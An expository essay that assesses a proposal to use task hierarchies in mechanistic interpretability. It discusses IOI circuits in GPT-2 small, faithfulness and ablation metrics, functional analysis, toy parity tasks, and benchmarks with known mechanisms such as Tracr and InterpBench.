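# Task decomposition and levels of explanation in mechanistic interpretability

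## The proposal and the terms it needs

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a field of machine learning, try to work out the algorithms inside trained neural networks. Programmers write only the training process, which adjusts a network's internal numbers until its outputs are good. The resulting algorithm can be inspected, but not in a form that a person can read. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes one main approach as reverse engineering in three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it. The first step is difficult because the components of the network's architecture do not obviously match the parts of its computation. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, and a whole layer is too coarse to study by itself.

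*A starting point for making sense of task structure (in machine learning)*, written in February 2024 by three users of the forum LessWrong (Kaarel, RP and jake_mendel), proposes starting with a network's tasks rather than its mechanisms. It suggests working out how the tasks divide and which belong together, then using the result to guide and check the search for mechanisms. This is appealing because tasks, unlike mechanisms, are visible from outside the network. Whether the approach works depends on whether structure in the tasks is evidence of structure in the network, and asking that precisely requires some vocabulary.

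### Inside a language model

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. The text then passes through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. An attention head moves information between positions. For a given token, it computes a weight for every earlier token and copies in information from those with high weights. An MLP block passes each position's numbers separately through a row of simple units called neurons. Every head and block reads from the residual stream and adds its result back in, so a head in the ninth layer receives the sum of everything computed before it. The numbers that a part produces on a particular input are its activations.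 At the end, the model turns the last position's residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it as the next token.

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. It is much less capable than today's models, but researchers have studied its internals more thoroughly than those of almost any other model. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, treat it as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLP blocks and whose edges run from each node to the later nodes that take its output as input. Even for this small model, the graph has 32,491 edges.

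### A task as a dataset

Most readers would complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, named this task indirect object identification (IOI), and it has since become a standard test case in the field. They wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. In 99.3% of over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. The right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, a gap that makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

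In this literature, the dataset specifies the task. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) formally defines a task as a human concept that researchers make concrete as a set of pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) of inputs and their correct outputs. The 2024 post uses the same definition but also allows a set of inputs alone.

A dataset fixes the answers but not the method. Wang and colleagues give a three-step algorithm that suffices for IOI:

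1. Find all the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs twice.
3. Output the name that is left.

These steps are subtasks ordered by the relation "step of", in which each step's result feeds the next. But another rule, "output the name that is not the subject of the last clause", gives identical answers on all 15 templates. Distinguishing the two rules requires passages outside the dataset, so Wang and colleagues added a sentence about Mary (that she had a good day, for instance) between the trip to the store and John's gift. Mary is still the right answer, but both names now occur twice. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of these passages, against 0.4% in control passages where the extra sentence repeated John instead. So the model does rely on repetition, which the original dataset could not have shown.

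### Circuits and the tests for them

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers consider responsible for a behaviour. Wang and colleagues found a circuit for IOI with 26 attention heads in seven classes, three of which match the three steps fairly well. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend back to the first "John" and record its position. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use that record to reduce later heads' attention to "John". These later heads, called name movers, therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. The remaining classes fit less neatly. For instance, two heads make the right answer less likely, and eight backup name movers take over the copying when someone disables the regular ones.

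Disabling a part is called ablation, and there are several ways to do it. Zero ablation sets the part's activation to zero, a value it may never take in normal operation. Mean ablation substitutes the part's average activation over some reference set of inputs. An interchange intervention, also called patching, substitutes the part's activation on one other input. Suppose we run GPT-2 small on the Mary and John sentence but give one head the activation it has when the last clause reads "Sally gave an apple to". In that sentence neither Mary nor John is repeated, and the model gives them about equal probability. If the swap lowers the probability of "Mary" relative to "John", the head was carrying information about the repetition.

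To test a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour survives. The measure is faithfulness. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, and Rai and colleagues both define it as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is a measure of performance, usually the logit difference between the right and the wrong answer; G is the full model; C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated; and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit performs like the full model, and 0 that it does no better than the empty one. Scores outside that range are possible, since a circuit can beat the full model or do worse than nothing.

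For the IOI circuit, m(G) is 3.56 and the circuit falls short by 0.46, so m(C) is 3.10. If the fully ablated model scores the two names equally, m(∅) is 0 and f = 3.10 / 3.56 = 0.87. Wang and colleagues report the same figure, using a version of the measure that leaves out m(∅). If the ablated model instead gave "Mary" a score 1.00 higher than the other name, the same circuit would score 2.10 / 2.56 = 0.82.

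The score depends on how the ablation is done. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the IOI circuit using different ablation methods. They varied whether they ablated nodes or edges, whether they replaced activations with averages or single substitutes, and whether they ablated all token positions or only those specified in the circuit. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Results also differed widely between sentences under a single method, so a good average can hide many sentences that the circuit fits poorly.

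Their explanation is that replacing activations with averages or substitutes drawn from similar sentences erases only what varies among those sentences. Wang and colleagues took their averages over sentences with three unrelated names, which removes the repetition but keeps the information that a name should come next. Any components that compute this information keep working outside the circuit, so the test does not detect them. Zero ablation would disable them, and a circuit found that way would have to include them. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. A dataset alone therefore does not fully specify which computation we are asking about.

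A faithful circuit can also be incomplete. If a model has two separate routes to the right answer and needs only one of them to succeed, each route alone would score a perfect 1, yet neither is the whole mechanism. Wang and colleagues checked for this by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and testing whether the two still agreed. They did when the heads were chosen at random or one class at a time. But when an automated search picked heads to maximize the disagreement, the gap reached 3.09, most of the original 3.56. The number of parts in a circuit also depends on the question being asked. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads in GPT-2 small that passes its own threshold of sufficiency and found three, all S-inhibition heads.

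The last measure compares two circuits with each other. The Jaccard index divides the number of edges they have in common by the number that appear in at least one of them:

J = |E₁ ∩ E₂| / |E₁ ∪ E₂|

Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 60 have 140 distinct edges between them, so J = 60/140, or about 0.43. That is a lot of overlap, since two circuits that each took a random 5% of a model's edges would score under 0.03. Even so, the index is a crude measure of whether two circuits work alike. Rai and colleagues built variants of the same task (active and passive sentences, say), found a circuit for each, and tested whether each circuit remained faithful on the other variant's sentences. Pairs that worked in both directions had a median Jaccard index of 0.54, pairs that worked in one direction 0.55, and pairs that worked in neither 0.45. Similarly, Hanna and colleagues found that the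 circuits from two circuit-finding methods overlapped heavily with the same reference circuits, but one method's circuits were more faithful than the other's.

### The argument of the post

*A starting point for making sense of task structure (in machine learning)* makes its case for interpretability in a few paragraphs, often hedged with "might" and "could". The case can be broken down into six premises.

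1. A model's behaviour divides into tasks.
2. Tasks share computation in a way that a hierarchy captures.
3. Researchers can find the hierarchy without first reverse engineering each circuit.
4. A correct reverse engineering must respect the hierarchy, so the hierarchy serves as ground truth.
5. Distances between tasks can pick out behaviours worth studying.
6. Cutting the hierarchy at different levels gives explanations at different resolutions.

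Premises 1 and 2 draw on the idea that a language model might be a collection of simple circuits, one for each narrow task, with a classifier that determines which of them to run on a given input. GPT-2 small would then contain the IOI circuit and something that recognises when a sentence calls for it. The hierarchy is a tree of tasks in which two tasks are close together if the model shares much computation between them. This relation differs from the one that orders the three steps of IOI, such as finding the repeated name, because a neighbour of IOI in the tree would be another whole task that uses much of the same machinery. In the simplest tree, the classifier picks one of many unrelated circuits and there is no further structure to describe, but the three authors consider this case unlikely.

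They also consider a rival picture, in which every circuit runs all the time but most have nothing to act on. The IOI study found no classifier, which could support this picture, but they reply that the study would have missed one. A component that always outputs "this is IOI" on IOI sentences has a constant output, and mean ablation preserves constants. The point is sound, and Miller and colleagues later made the same observation about the machinery that makes the model predict a name. However, it only removes a piece of counter-evidence and does not show that a classifier exists. In a comment under the post, one reader doubted that there is a firm line between recognising a task and carrying it out.

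The post itself raises a difficulty with Premise 1. Someone has to choose the datasets, and what looks like one task to a person may be several tasks for the model, or part of a larger one. The post describes this mismatch as plausibly the default. The IOI results of Rai and colleagues suggest this concern is justified. In 21 comparisons between variants of IOI across three models, the two circuits could replace each other in only 3. In 14, the substitution worked in one direction, which might mean that one mechanism contains the other, and in 4 it failed in both. If even the circuits for variants of IOI are mostly not interchangeable, a hand-written list of tasks is a doubtful basis for a hierarchy.

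Premise 3 would let researchers compute a distance between tasks instead of spending months on each circuit. They could base the distance on, for example, how similar the model's activations are on the two datasets or how much training on one helps with the other. Such methods could differ considerably from ordinary circuit analysis, and the post argues that their results would be useful even if nobody later found the circuits. It adds that any one of the methods it suggests might not measure a reasonable kind of similarity.

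Premise 4 matters most. Reverse engineering has no known correct answer to check a circuit against, and faithfulness, the usual substitute, depends on the ablation method. An independently established hierarchy would provide an outside check. If it placed IOI right next to another task, but two research teams published circuits for the two tasks that shared almost no edges, at least one of the circuits would have to be wrong or badly incomplete. This check works only if the hierarchy is more trustworthy than the circuits. Otherwise, the conflict could equally be evidence against the hierarchy.

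Premises 5 and 6 require less. A rough map of tasks could help someone decide what to investigate even if it isn't ground truth, so premise 5 could hold even if premise 4 fails. Under premise 6, the level of detail can be chosen to suit the purpose, from a broad account of a whole family of tasks to a close account of a single task. The post does not say how to turn a cut through the tree into an explanation of the network. It also mentions hoped-for uses outside interpretability, including predicting which abilities can be removed from a model without damaging others.

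The post describes its contributions as "two very initial starting points" (the case for studying task decompositions and a list of possible distance measures) and says that not much time went into it. It would be unfair to judge it as a worked-out theory, but premise 4 depends on one of the things it sets aside.

### Whose decomposition?

"Task decomposition" can mean two things. It can mean a division of the data. One might say that natural language contains the problem of working out who received the apple, and that this problem has parts regardless of what solves it. Or it can mean the way one particular model divides up its work. The post relates the two senses in three ways. Each kind of decomposition can suggest guesses about the other. The first sense may just be the second with the solver left unmentioned, though the authors suspect there is more to it. And if many different solvers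 divided the data in the same way, that would be a reason to take the first sense seriously. The authors then write that they "won't track this distinction".

This distinction settles whether premise 4 holds. A correct account of GPT-2 small must, almost by definition, match how the model divides its work, but it need not match how the task divides on paper. For example, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, contrasts how GPT-2 small and a version of Mamba solve IOI. Mamba is a language model that carries a running state forward through the text where a transformer uses attention heads. The Mamba model shifts each name forward by one position and does the key operations inside the hidden state of its 39th layer. The dataset and the right answers are the same, but Mamba has no name mover heads. The two models may still share a decomposition at some coarser level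 of description.

There is some evidence of agreement between models. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) examined IOI in six transformers (three sizes of GPT-2 and one model each from the LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen families). In each, it found a "core", a small set of directions in the activations through which an intervention reverses the model's answer. It then measured how closely the cores of different models vary together from prompt to prompt, after removing the variation explained by the task and the sentence template. The three strongest correlations averaged 0.65, 0.58 and 0.52 across the 15 pairs of models, against 0.29, 0.25 and 0.23 when the prompts were shuffled. The correlations are well above chance but well below 1. All six models are transformers, and three are from the same family, so the agreement may be due as much to their common architecture as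 to the structure of language.

Premises 3 and 4 are therefore in tension. If the hierarchy comes from the data, researchers can have it before they examine the model, but GPT-2 small and Mamba both satisfy it, and researchers cannot use it to distinguish a correct account of either model from an incorrect one. If the hierarchy comes from the model, it does constrain the account, but researchers have to extract it with a measurement that needs its own check.

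## Kinds of task hierarchy and how they differ

A hierarchy can place one task under another in several senses. Finding the repeated name comes under indirect object identification because it is part of the procedure. Writing French poetry comes under writing poetry because it is one kind of poetry writing. Some tasks also come under others because a learner needs them first. *A starting point for making sense of task structure (in machine learning)* uses all three relations at different points, and each relation leads to different expectations about what is inside a network.

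### Three relations

Task A is a **step of** task B if carrying out B uses the result of A. Two tasks are of the same **kind** if the model uses much of the same computation for both. Tasks that share computation in this way form a larger group, and each task is a **kind of** that group. Task A is a **prerequisite of** task B if a learner has to acquire A before it can acquire B.

The word "subtask" can mean either a step in a task or a kind of that task. In a footnote, the post describes generalisation as applying an understanding of one subtask, such as writing English poetry, to another, such as writing French poetry. These are kinds of poetry writing rather than steps in it, because neither produces an input to the other. The names of the tasks don't show whether a given model uses the same computation for both.

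Another footnote gives an example of prerequisites. The authors expect that what a model must learn for vaccine design and for bioweapon design lies along almost the same path, with a fork near the end. To remove only the dangerous ability, someone could take the model back along the weapons path as far as the fork, but going further would damage vaccine design too. They add that this might not work on a system that is good at research, since it could rediscover what it had lost.

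A tree of steps and a tree of kinds can place the same pair of tasks differently. For example, finding the repeated name and copying out the remaining name are both steps in indirect object identification (IOI), so a tree of steps puts them side by side. But different attention heads do the two jobs, so a tree of kinds based on shared computation would put them far apart.

A step in a procedure is usually also a prerequisite for learning it, since a learner who lacks the step cannot carry out the whole procedure. But some prerequisites are not steps in the final procedure. For example, a child might learn to multiply by repeated addition and later switch to memorised tables, which no longer involve repeated addition. Similarly, a network could pass through stages during training that its final mechanism does not contain.

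### Functional analysis

Philosophers have studied the step-of relation for decades under the name of functional analysis. In *Functional analysis* (1975), Cummins describes it as a way to explain what a system can do. The explanation divides a capacity into other capacities of the system or its parts, and shows that exercising them in an organised way amounts to exercising the original one. "Organised" means that someone could write the arrangement as a program or flow chart.

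His main example is an assembly line. Each station does one job, and the line can make the product because the stations can do their jobs and the jobs are done in the right order. If the line makes several products, a worker's skill may be irrelevant to one and essential to another. Stirring also has different functions in different recipes. So we can't say what a part is for, whether it is a worker or an attention head, without first naming the larger task.

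Cummins also argues that a division is more informative when its steps are simpler than the task and different in type from it, so that much of the explanation lies in how the steps are organised. He contrasts this with an account of the circulatory system's noise in which each organ contributes its own noise, which is true but explains very little. The three-step algorithm for IOI meets this standard fairly well, since none of its steps itself involves understanding who received the apple.

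A good division of a task may still be the wrong one for a particular system. Cummins's later essay *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"* compares two machines that multiply, one by the method taught in school and the other by repeated addition. They give identical answers, but they can be told apart by how long they take. The machine that uses repeated addition takes twice as long to work out 24 × N as 12 × N, while the time for the school method depends roughly on the number of digits.

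The same essay uses the example of multiplying 27 by 32. The school method gives 54 + 810 = 864 and requires steps such as multiplying 2 by 7 and adding 5 to 1 in the tens column. A person can do these steps but, as far as anyone knows, has no component whose job is to multiply 2 by 7. Cummins concludes that functional analysis constrains the division of a system into parts only indirectly. An analysis must eventually reach steps that someone can explain by examining the system itself. Until it does, there is no reason to suppose it describes how this system does the task.

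Piccinini and Craver, in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience* (2011), see less of a gap. They argue that a functional analysis is a sketch of a mechanism with some of the structure left out, and that filling in that structure makes it a full mechanistic explanation. The three steps of IOI would then be an incomplete description of a circuit, which Wang and colleagues partly completed by matching heads to steps. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, applies this view to neural networks and calls the matching "localisation". Researchers link each operation in the task decomposition to a component and must then show that something in the system performs it.

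Rabiza gives the example of Cammarata and colleagues, who studied how InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, detects curves. They sorted the neurons of its first five layers into families and traced a sequence from simple edge filters to lines, then early curves, and finally curves. They then set the weights of a blank network by hand to carry out the same steps, and its curve detectors closely resembled the trained ones. This resemblance is much better evidence than a plausible list of steps. However, it shows only that the steps are sufficient to produce similar detectors, and the researchers found those steps by looking inside the network first.

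In *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, Rumana (2025) uses a 1960s memory experiment by the psychologist Sternberg to examine how much the task alone can reveal. Participants saw a list of numbers, waited, saw a test number, and pulled one of two levers to indicate whether it had been on the list. The task has a chain of five parts: marks on paper stand for digits, the digits denote numbers, the test number is or isn't on the list, this makes one answer true, and the true answer makes one lever correct. In a matching chain, the participant encodes the marks, represents the numbers, checks the list, reaches a verdict, and pulls the lever.

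The task does not determine how participants check the list. They could stop at the first match or always go through to the end. Sternberg found equal response times whether or not the test number was on the list. If participants stopped at a match, "yes" answers should have been faster on average, so he concluded that they checked every entry. Rumana takes this to show that the structure of a task corresponds to a coarse description of the mechanism, and that the finer description has to come from experiment.

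Even the coarse correspondence depends on the example. Any mechanism that does Sternberg's task must take in the numbers before comparing them. But multiplication has no such required middle stage, and the two machines Cummins describes differ in their main steps as well as in the details. Rumana's argument also assumes that a task exists independently of whatever performs it, which many philosophers would dispute. If a task is what a mechanism does, its structure cannot be an independent source of information about the mechanism. This is the same distinction between the data's decomposition and the model's that the 2024 post left open.

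### Toy tasks with labelled layers

One proposal for comparing ways of measuring task structure is to use artificial tasks whose relations are chosen in advance. It adapts a synthetic problem called multitask sparse parity, in which each input is a string of control bits and data bits. The control bits are all 0 except for a single 1, whose position identifies the task. Each task is a different logical function of the data bits. In the original problem the tasks are unrelated, so the only hierarchy is a flat list.

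One variant builds each task out of layers. Suppose there are three, and each offers a choice of two functions: f₀ or f₁ in the first layer, g₀ or g₁ in the second, and h₀ or h₁ in the third. A three-digit label records the choices. Task 011 applies f₀ to the data, then g₁ to the result, then h₁ to that result:

011: h₁(g₁(f₀(x)))

111: h₁(g₁(f₁(x)))

These two tasks differ in one of three layers, so the Hamming distance between their labels (the number of digits in which they differ) is 1.

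In another variant, the digits select a path through a tree. The first digit again selects f₀ or f₁, but each choice leads to its own pair of functions in the second layer, and each of those functions leads to its own pair in the third. Tasks 011 and 111 differ in the first digit, so they have no function in common, even though their last two digits match. Tasks 011 and 010 differ only in the last digit, so they share the functions in the first two layers.

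| Pair of tasks | Layers shared if each layer has one common pair of functions | Layers shared if the labels are paths in a tree |
|---|---|---|
| 011 and 111 | 2 | 0 |
| 011 and 001 | 2 | 1 |
| 011 and 010 | 2 | 2 |

Both variants have 8 labels, but the first needs only 6 different functions and the second needs 14 (2 + 4 + 8). A network trained on the first could reuse most of what it had learned for 011 when learning 111, but a network trained on the second could reuse none of it.

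Both variants also combine two of the relations. The layers are steps within a task, and the number of layers two tasks share determines how close they are in kind. Here we can work out the second relation from a full list of each task's steps, because the functions have names and we can see when two tasks use the same one, but nothing in a trained network comes with such a name.

### Trees and general graphs

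The variant with common functions cannot be drawn as a tree. In a tree, if task A shares its first two layers with B, and B shares its first two with C, then A must share its first two with C. In this variant, tasks 000 and 001 share two layers, and so do 001 and 011, but 000 and 011 share only one. Any tree would therefore show at least one pair as more similar or less similar than it is.

This gives a simple test of the tree assumption. Any three tasks form three pairs, and in a tree like this, the two pairs that share the least computation must share equal amounts. A researcher who has measured how much computation a model shares between many pairs of tasks could check how often this holds before drawing a tree. The check matters because hierarchical clustering produces a tree from any set of distances, even if a tree describes them poorly.

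Passing the test isn't enough, however, as another of the post's toy families shows. Each task in it combines two parts. A part takes the XOR of a set of bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and the task outputs 1 only if both parts do. Consider three such tasks:

- Task A uses the XOR of bits 1 and 2 and the XOR of bits 3 and 4.
- Task B uses the XOR of bits 3 and 4 and the XOR of bits 5 and 6.
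- Task C uses the XOR of bits 5 and 6 and the XOR of bits 1 and 2.

Each pair of tasks shares one component, so all three distances are equal and a tree with three branches from a single trunk fits them perfectly. That tree would wrongly suggest that all three tasks use a common component.

In the last family, each task is the XOR of one set of bits, and the proposed measure of true similarity between two tasks is the overlap between their sets. A network might not reflect this overlap either. The XOR of bits 1, 2 and 3 is the same in whatever order the network combines them, so two tasks that both involve bits 2 and 3 need not share any intermediate result.

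A more general graph can represent all of these cases, with a node for each part and each task and an arrow from each part to every task that uses it. A part can then have several tasks above it, as a worker on Cummins's assembly line can contribute to several products. Mechanisms are often organised this way, and Rabiza notes that they can include forks, joins and cycles as well as straight sequences.

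One commenter on the post similarly wondered whether we should generally expect a tree that first identifies the task and then runs its algorithm, since a network might relate its structures in some other way. They had no concrete example and accepted that it was up to them to find tasks that a tree does not describe naturally. The post already included some, because three of its four toy families allow tasks to share parts in overlapping ways. These tasks are invented, so they show only that the assumption can fail, and how often it fails in language models still has to be measured.

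Premise 2 of the argument, that tasks share computation in a way that a hierarchy captures, is therefore easier to defend if "hierarchy" includes general graphs, but Premise 6 becomes harder to defend. Cutting a tree at a given height puts each task in exactly one group. A graph with overlapping parts has no such natural cuts, so its levels have to be defined another way, for instance by nested causal models, in which one variable of a simple model expands into several variables of a more detailed one.

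### A classifier or circuits that always run

The toy tasks also assume an answer to how a network knows which task to do. The control bits announce it. Ordinary text has no control bits, so if a language model chooses among simple circuits, it must work out the choice from the words. In the classifier picture, one part of the model computes a task label c(x) from the input x, and the output comes from the circuit with that label:

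output = f_c(x)(x)

If the circuits are unrelated, the model makes a single choice and the tree has a depth of 1. In a deeper tree, the model would make a series of choices, with some computation shared along the way.

In the rival picture there is no choice to make. Every circuit runs on every input, and the model adds up their results:

output = g₁(x) + g₂(x) + … + gₙ(x)

Most of the terms are close to zero on any one input because what their circuits detect is absent. On this account, the heads that detect repeated names run on every sentence, and they affect the answer in "John gave an apple to" only because "John" has occurred before. Two tasks can still share computation by depending on many of the same terms. But the branching points of a tree would no longer correspond to places where the model selects one branch over another.

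The two pictures also overlap. Each always-running circuit might contain its own small detector that switches it on, in which case the model would have many local classifiers and no central one. A useful experiment would therefore test whether some component represents the choice of task separately from the computation that performs it.

Mean ablation over IOI sentences cannot detect a component that classifies sentences as IOI or not, because it leaves outputs that are constant across those sentences unchanged. If a component outputs 1 on IOI sentences and 0 on everything else, the ablation replaces 1 with 1, and the component appears unimportant even if the IOI circuit does nothing without it. Substituting the component's output on another IOI sentence has the same problem. According to the post, a classifier missed in this way could well be more complex than the circuit the researchers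 found.

Averaging over a broader collection of text would remove the blind spot. If one sentence in a hundred were an IOI sentence, the average would be 0.01 and the ablation would practically switch the component off. But the ablation would also remove everything else IOI sentences have in common. A collapse in performance would show that the model depends on something constant across the dataset, which might not be a decision about the task.

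An interchange intervention between tasks would be more specific. A researcher could run the model on an IOI sentence but replace one component's activation with its activation on a sentence that calls for a different task. If the model then carried out the other task on the words of the IOI sentence, that component would carry the choice of task. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the choice might be spread over many components.

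### Broad distinctions before fine ones

The post cites one line of research as a reason to expect trees. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) tries to explain why children tend to learn broad categories, such as animals and plants, before finer ones, such as birds and fish. The paper studies a network that receives an item (a canary, say) and predicts its properties (it can fly). The network is linear, meaning it only multiplies and adds, and has one hidden layer between input and output. It is simple enough that the equations describing its training can be solved exactly.

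They start from the table of associations between items and properties and apply singular value decomposition, a standard technique that separates a table into independent patterns and gives each a strength, s. With data generated from a branching tree, the patterns turn out to match the branches, and broader branches have larger values of s. If training starts from very small weights, the time the network takes to learn a pattern is

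t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

where τ sets the overall speed of training and ε is the small starting value. Apart from the slowly changing logarithm, doubling the strength of a pattern halves the time.

In a small example, a network learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Each has one property of its own, such as the canary's ability to fly. The two animals also share a property (they move), and the two plants share another (they have roots). The pattern that separates animals from plants is √3 times as strong as the one that separates the canary from the salmon, so the network learns it in a little over half the time. Between these two points in training, the network predicts more and more strongly that a salmon can fly, because it already separates animals from plants but doesn't yet separate birds from fish.

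A network with no hidden layer can learn the same associations from the same data, but it doesn't go through these stages. Its learning time is τ ln(s/ε), without the division by s, so it learns all the patterns at nearly the same time. Hierarchy in the data is therefore not enough to produce a hierarchical order of learning.

The network learns broad distinctions first because they are stronger, not because the finer ones depend on them. Each pattern's learning time depends on its own strength and not on whether the network has learned any other pattern. Saxe and colleagues describe data in which the order of learning changes while the tree of kinds stays the same. If categories at an intermediate level are sufficiently unlike one another, the distinctions between them become the strongest, and the network learns them faster than the broader ones.

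The result has two further gaps as support for trees of tasks. First, the network has a single task, predicting the properties of items, and the tree arranges those items. It would take another argument to get from there to a tree of tasks that share computation. Second, the network learns trees only when the data contain them. Saxe and colleagues show that it learns rings, grids and linear orderings just as readily, and they point out that real subjects can mix structures. For example, the distinction between male and female cuts across the classification of animals and plants.

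They also compared pairs of networks that had learned the same associations from different random starting weights. When the starting weights were small, individual neurons differed between the two networks, but both networks represented the same items as similar. When the starting weights were large, even those similarities differed, although the networks still gave the same outputs for every item. So even in a model simple enough to solve on paper, the structure of the data determines which items the network represents as similar only if the starting weights are small.

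## What it means for a hierarchy to be ground truth

Under Premise 4, a correct reverse engineering must respect the task hierarchy, so any circuit that conflicts with the hierarchy must be wrong. In most of machine learning, ground truth is the known right answer used to score a prediction. Interpretability researchers use the term for three things, and only one is a known right answer about what happens inside a network.

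### Task structure, mechanism and reference circuit

The first is known task structure, a division of a function that holds regardless of what computes it. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers on short logic proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. In one task, the model has proofs of p and q and must produce the command that proves "p and q". In another, it must prove "(p and q) or r" with no proof of r available. The right command chooses the left side of the "or" and builds "p and q" inside it, so the answer to the first task appears inside the answer to the second. We can see this from the tasks alone, but we can't tell from it whether a network that has learned both tasks builds "p and q" with the same parts each time or has learned the longer command as a separate pattern.

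The second is a known mechanism. Researchers know what some networks compute because they set the weights themselves or trained the network to match a specification. An explanation of such a network can be right or wrong in the ordinary sense, but the answer applies only to that network. Researchers can use it to show that a method of explanation works there, but using the method on GPT-2 small requires a further argument that the two networks are similar enough.

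The third is a reference circuit from an earlier study, such as the 26 attention heads that Wang and colleagues found for indirect object identification (IOI). If a new circuit matches it, the two studies agree, but both could still be wrong. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that circuits found by hand are not completely faithful, so nobody can guarantee that the model really uses them.

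A hierarchy that comes from the data is the first kind of ground truth. The 2024 post proposes using it as the second kind, to settle what a particular network does. A hierarchy measured from the model's own activations is none of the three kinds, because it is a finding that needs checking.

### From a program to a set of weights

One way to make a network with a known mechanism is to start from a program. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations roughly match the parts of a transformer. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position separately, as an MLP block does. A select operation specifies which positions each position reads from, and an aggregate operation averages the values at those positions. Together, select and aggregate correspond to an attention head.

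Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, present a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Their main example, called frac_prevs, computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. Slightly simplified, the program has three lines:

`is_x = 1 if tokens == "x" else 0`

`prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)`

`frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)`

The first line marks every x with a 1. The second makes each position look at itself and everything before it, and the third averages the marks it finds there. On the input "x a c x", the values are:

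| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr represents the program as a graph with a node for each operation and computes which values each node can take. It then translates the nodes one at a time. The is_x line becomes an MLP block, and the other two lines become an attention head. It assigns these parts to layers so that each comes after the parts it depends on, and reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable. Finally, it writes the weights. The compiled frac_prevs model has a residual stream with 14 dimensions, of which twelve hold the input, one holds is_x and one holds frac_prevs.

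This network is fully understood, which makes it useful for testing but also unrealistic. Most of its weights are zero, and no dimension has more than one use. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The frac_prevs model still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A compressed sorting model also reached nearly perfect accuracy, but the similarity between its layers' outputs and the original ones stayed around 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. The original model used a separate dimension for each position a number could move to, while the compressed model seemed to store the position as a single quantity. The compiler's labels therefore no longer described the network exactly.

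Gupta and colleagues keep the program but train the weights. Their collection, InterpBench, contains 86 small transformers, nearly all based on compiled RASP programs. Before training a network, they assign each operation in the program to a part of the network. For frac_prevs, they assign is_x to the MLP block in the first layer and the averaging to the third attention head in the second layer. During training, they make matching interchange interventions on the program and the network, and penalise any difference between the two outputs.

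For example, suppose the input is "x a c x" and we replace the is_x values with those from "a a c x". The program's output changes from 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 to 0, 0, 0, 1/4. The network's output must change in the same way when we replace its MLP block's activations with those from "a a c x".

This procedure, called interchange intervention training, does not intervene on parts of the network with no assigned operation, so the MLP block could hold the right value while some unassigned head also altered the answer. Gupta and colleagues found that this happens even in networks that respond perfectly to all the matched swaps. Their stricter version of the training also swaps activations in the unassigned parts and penalises any resulting change in the output.

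Even the stricter training leaves some doubt about the mechanism. In InterpBench's tests of the finished networks, only the assigned parts mattered under mean ablation, but some unassigned parts also mattered under zero ablation. InterpBench says this may mean that the circuits are not entirely true, but notes that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. The training has the same limitation as mean ablation, since it lets unassigned parts make a constant contribution that the network may need. We therefore know only which parts of an InterpBench network account for the differences between its answers.

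That is still enough to compare methods. ACDC finds circuits by testing connections with interventions and removing those that make little difference, while subnetwork probing learns which parts to keep. The two looked about equally good in an earlier comparison that relied mostly on circuits found by hand, but ACDC was clearly better on 16 InterpBench networks (p ≈ 0.0004). Some of its lead may come from the benchmark, because subnetwork probing relies on gradients, which measure how small changes inside a network affect its output, and the gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because of the unusual training. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled models as a minimum bar, and the same caution seems right here. It is hard to trust a method that fails when the answer is known, but even a method that succeeds might fail on a language model.

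### Explaining what the parts do

A circuit shows which parts matter, but explaining it also requires describing what each part does. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this second task, AgenticInterpBench, which contains 84 InterpBench circuits with 163 parts. They traced each part back to the operation it carries out in the program, then labeled it with one of five abstract roles and a description of what it does in its particular task. In frac_prevs, for example, the MLP block is an "indicator" that computes whether the token at each position is x, and the attention head is an "aggregator" that computes the fraction over previous positions.

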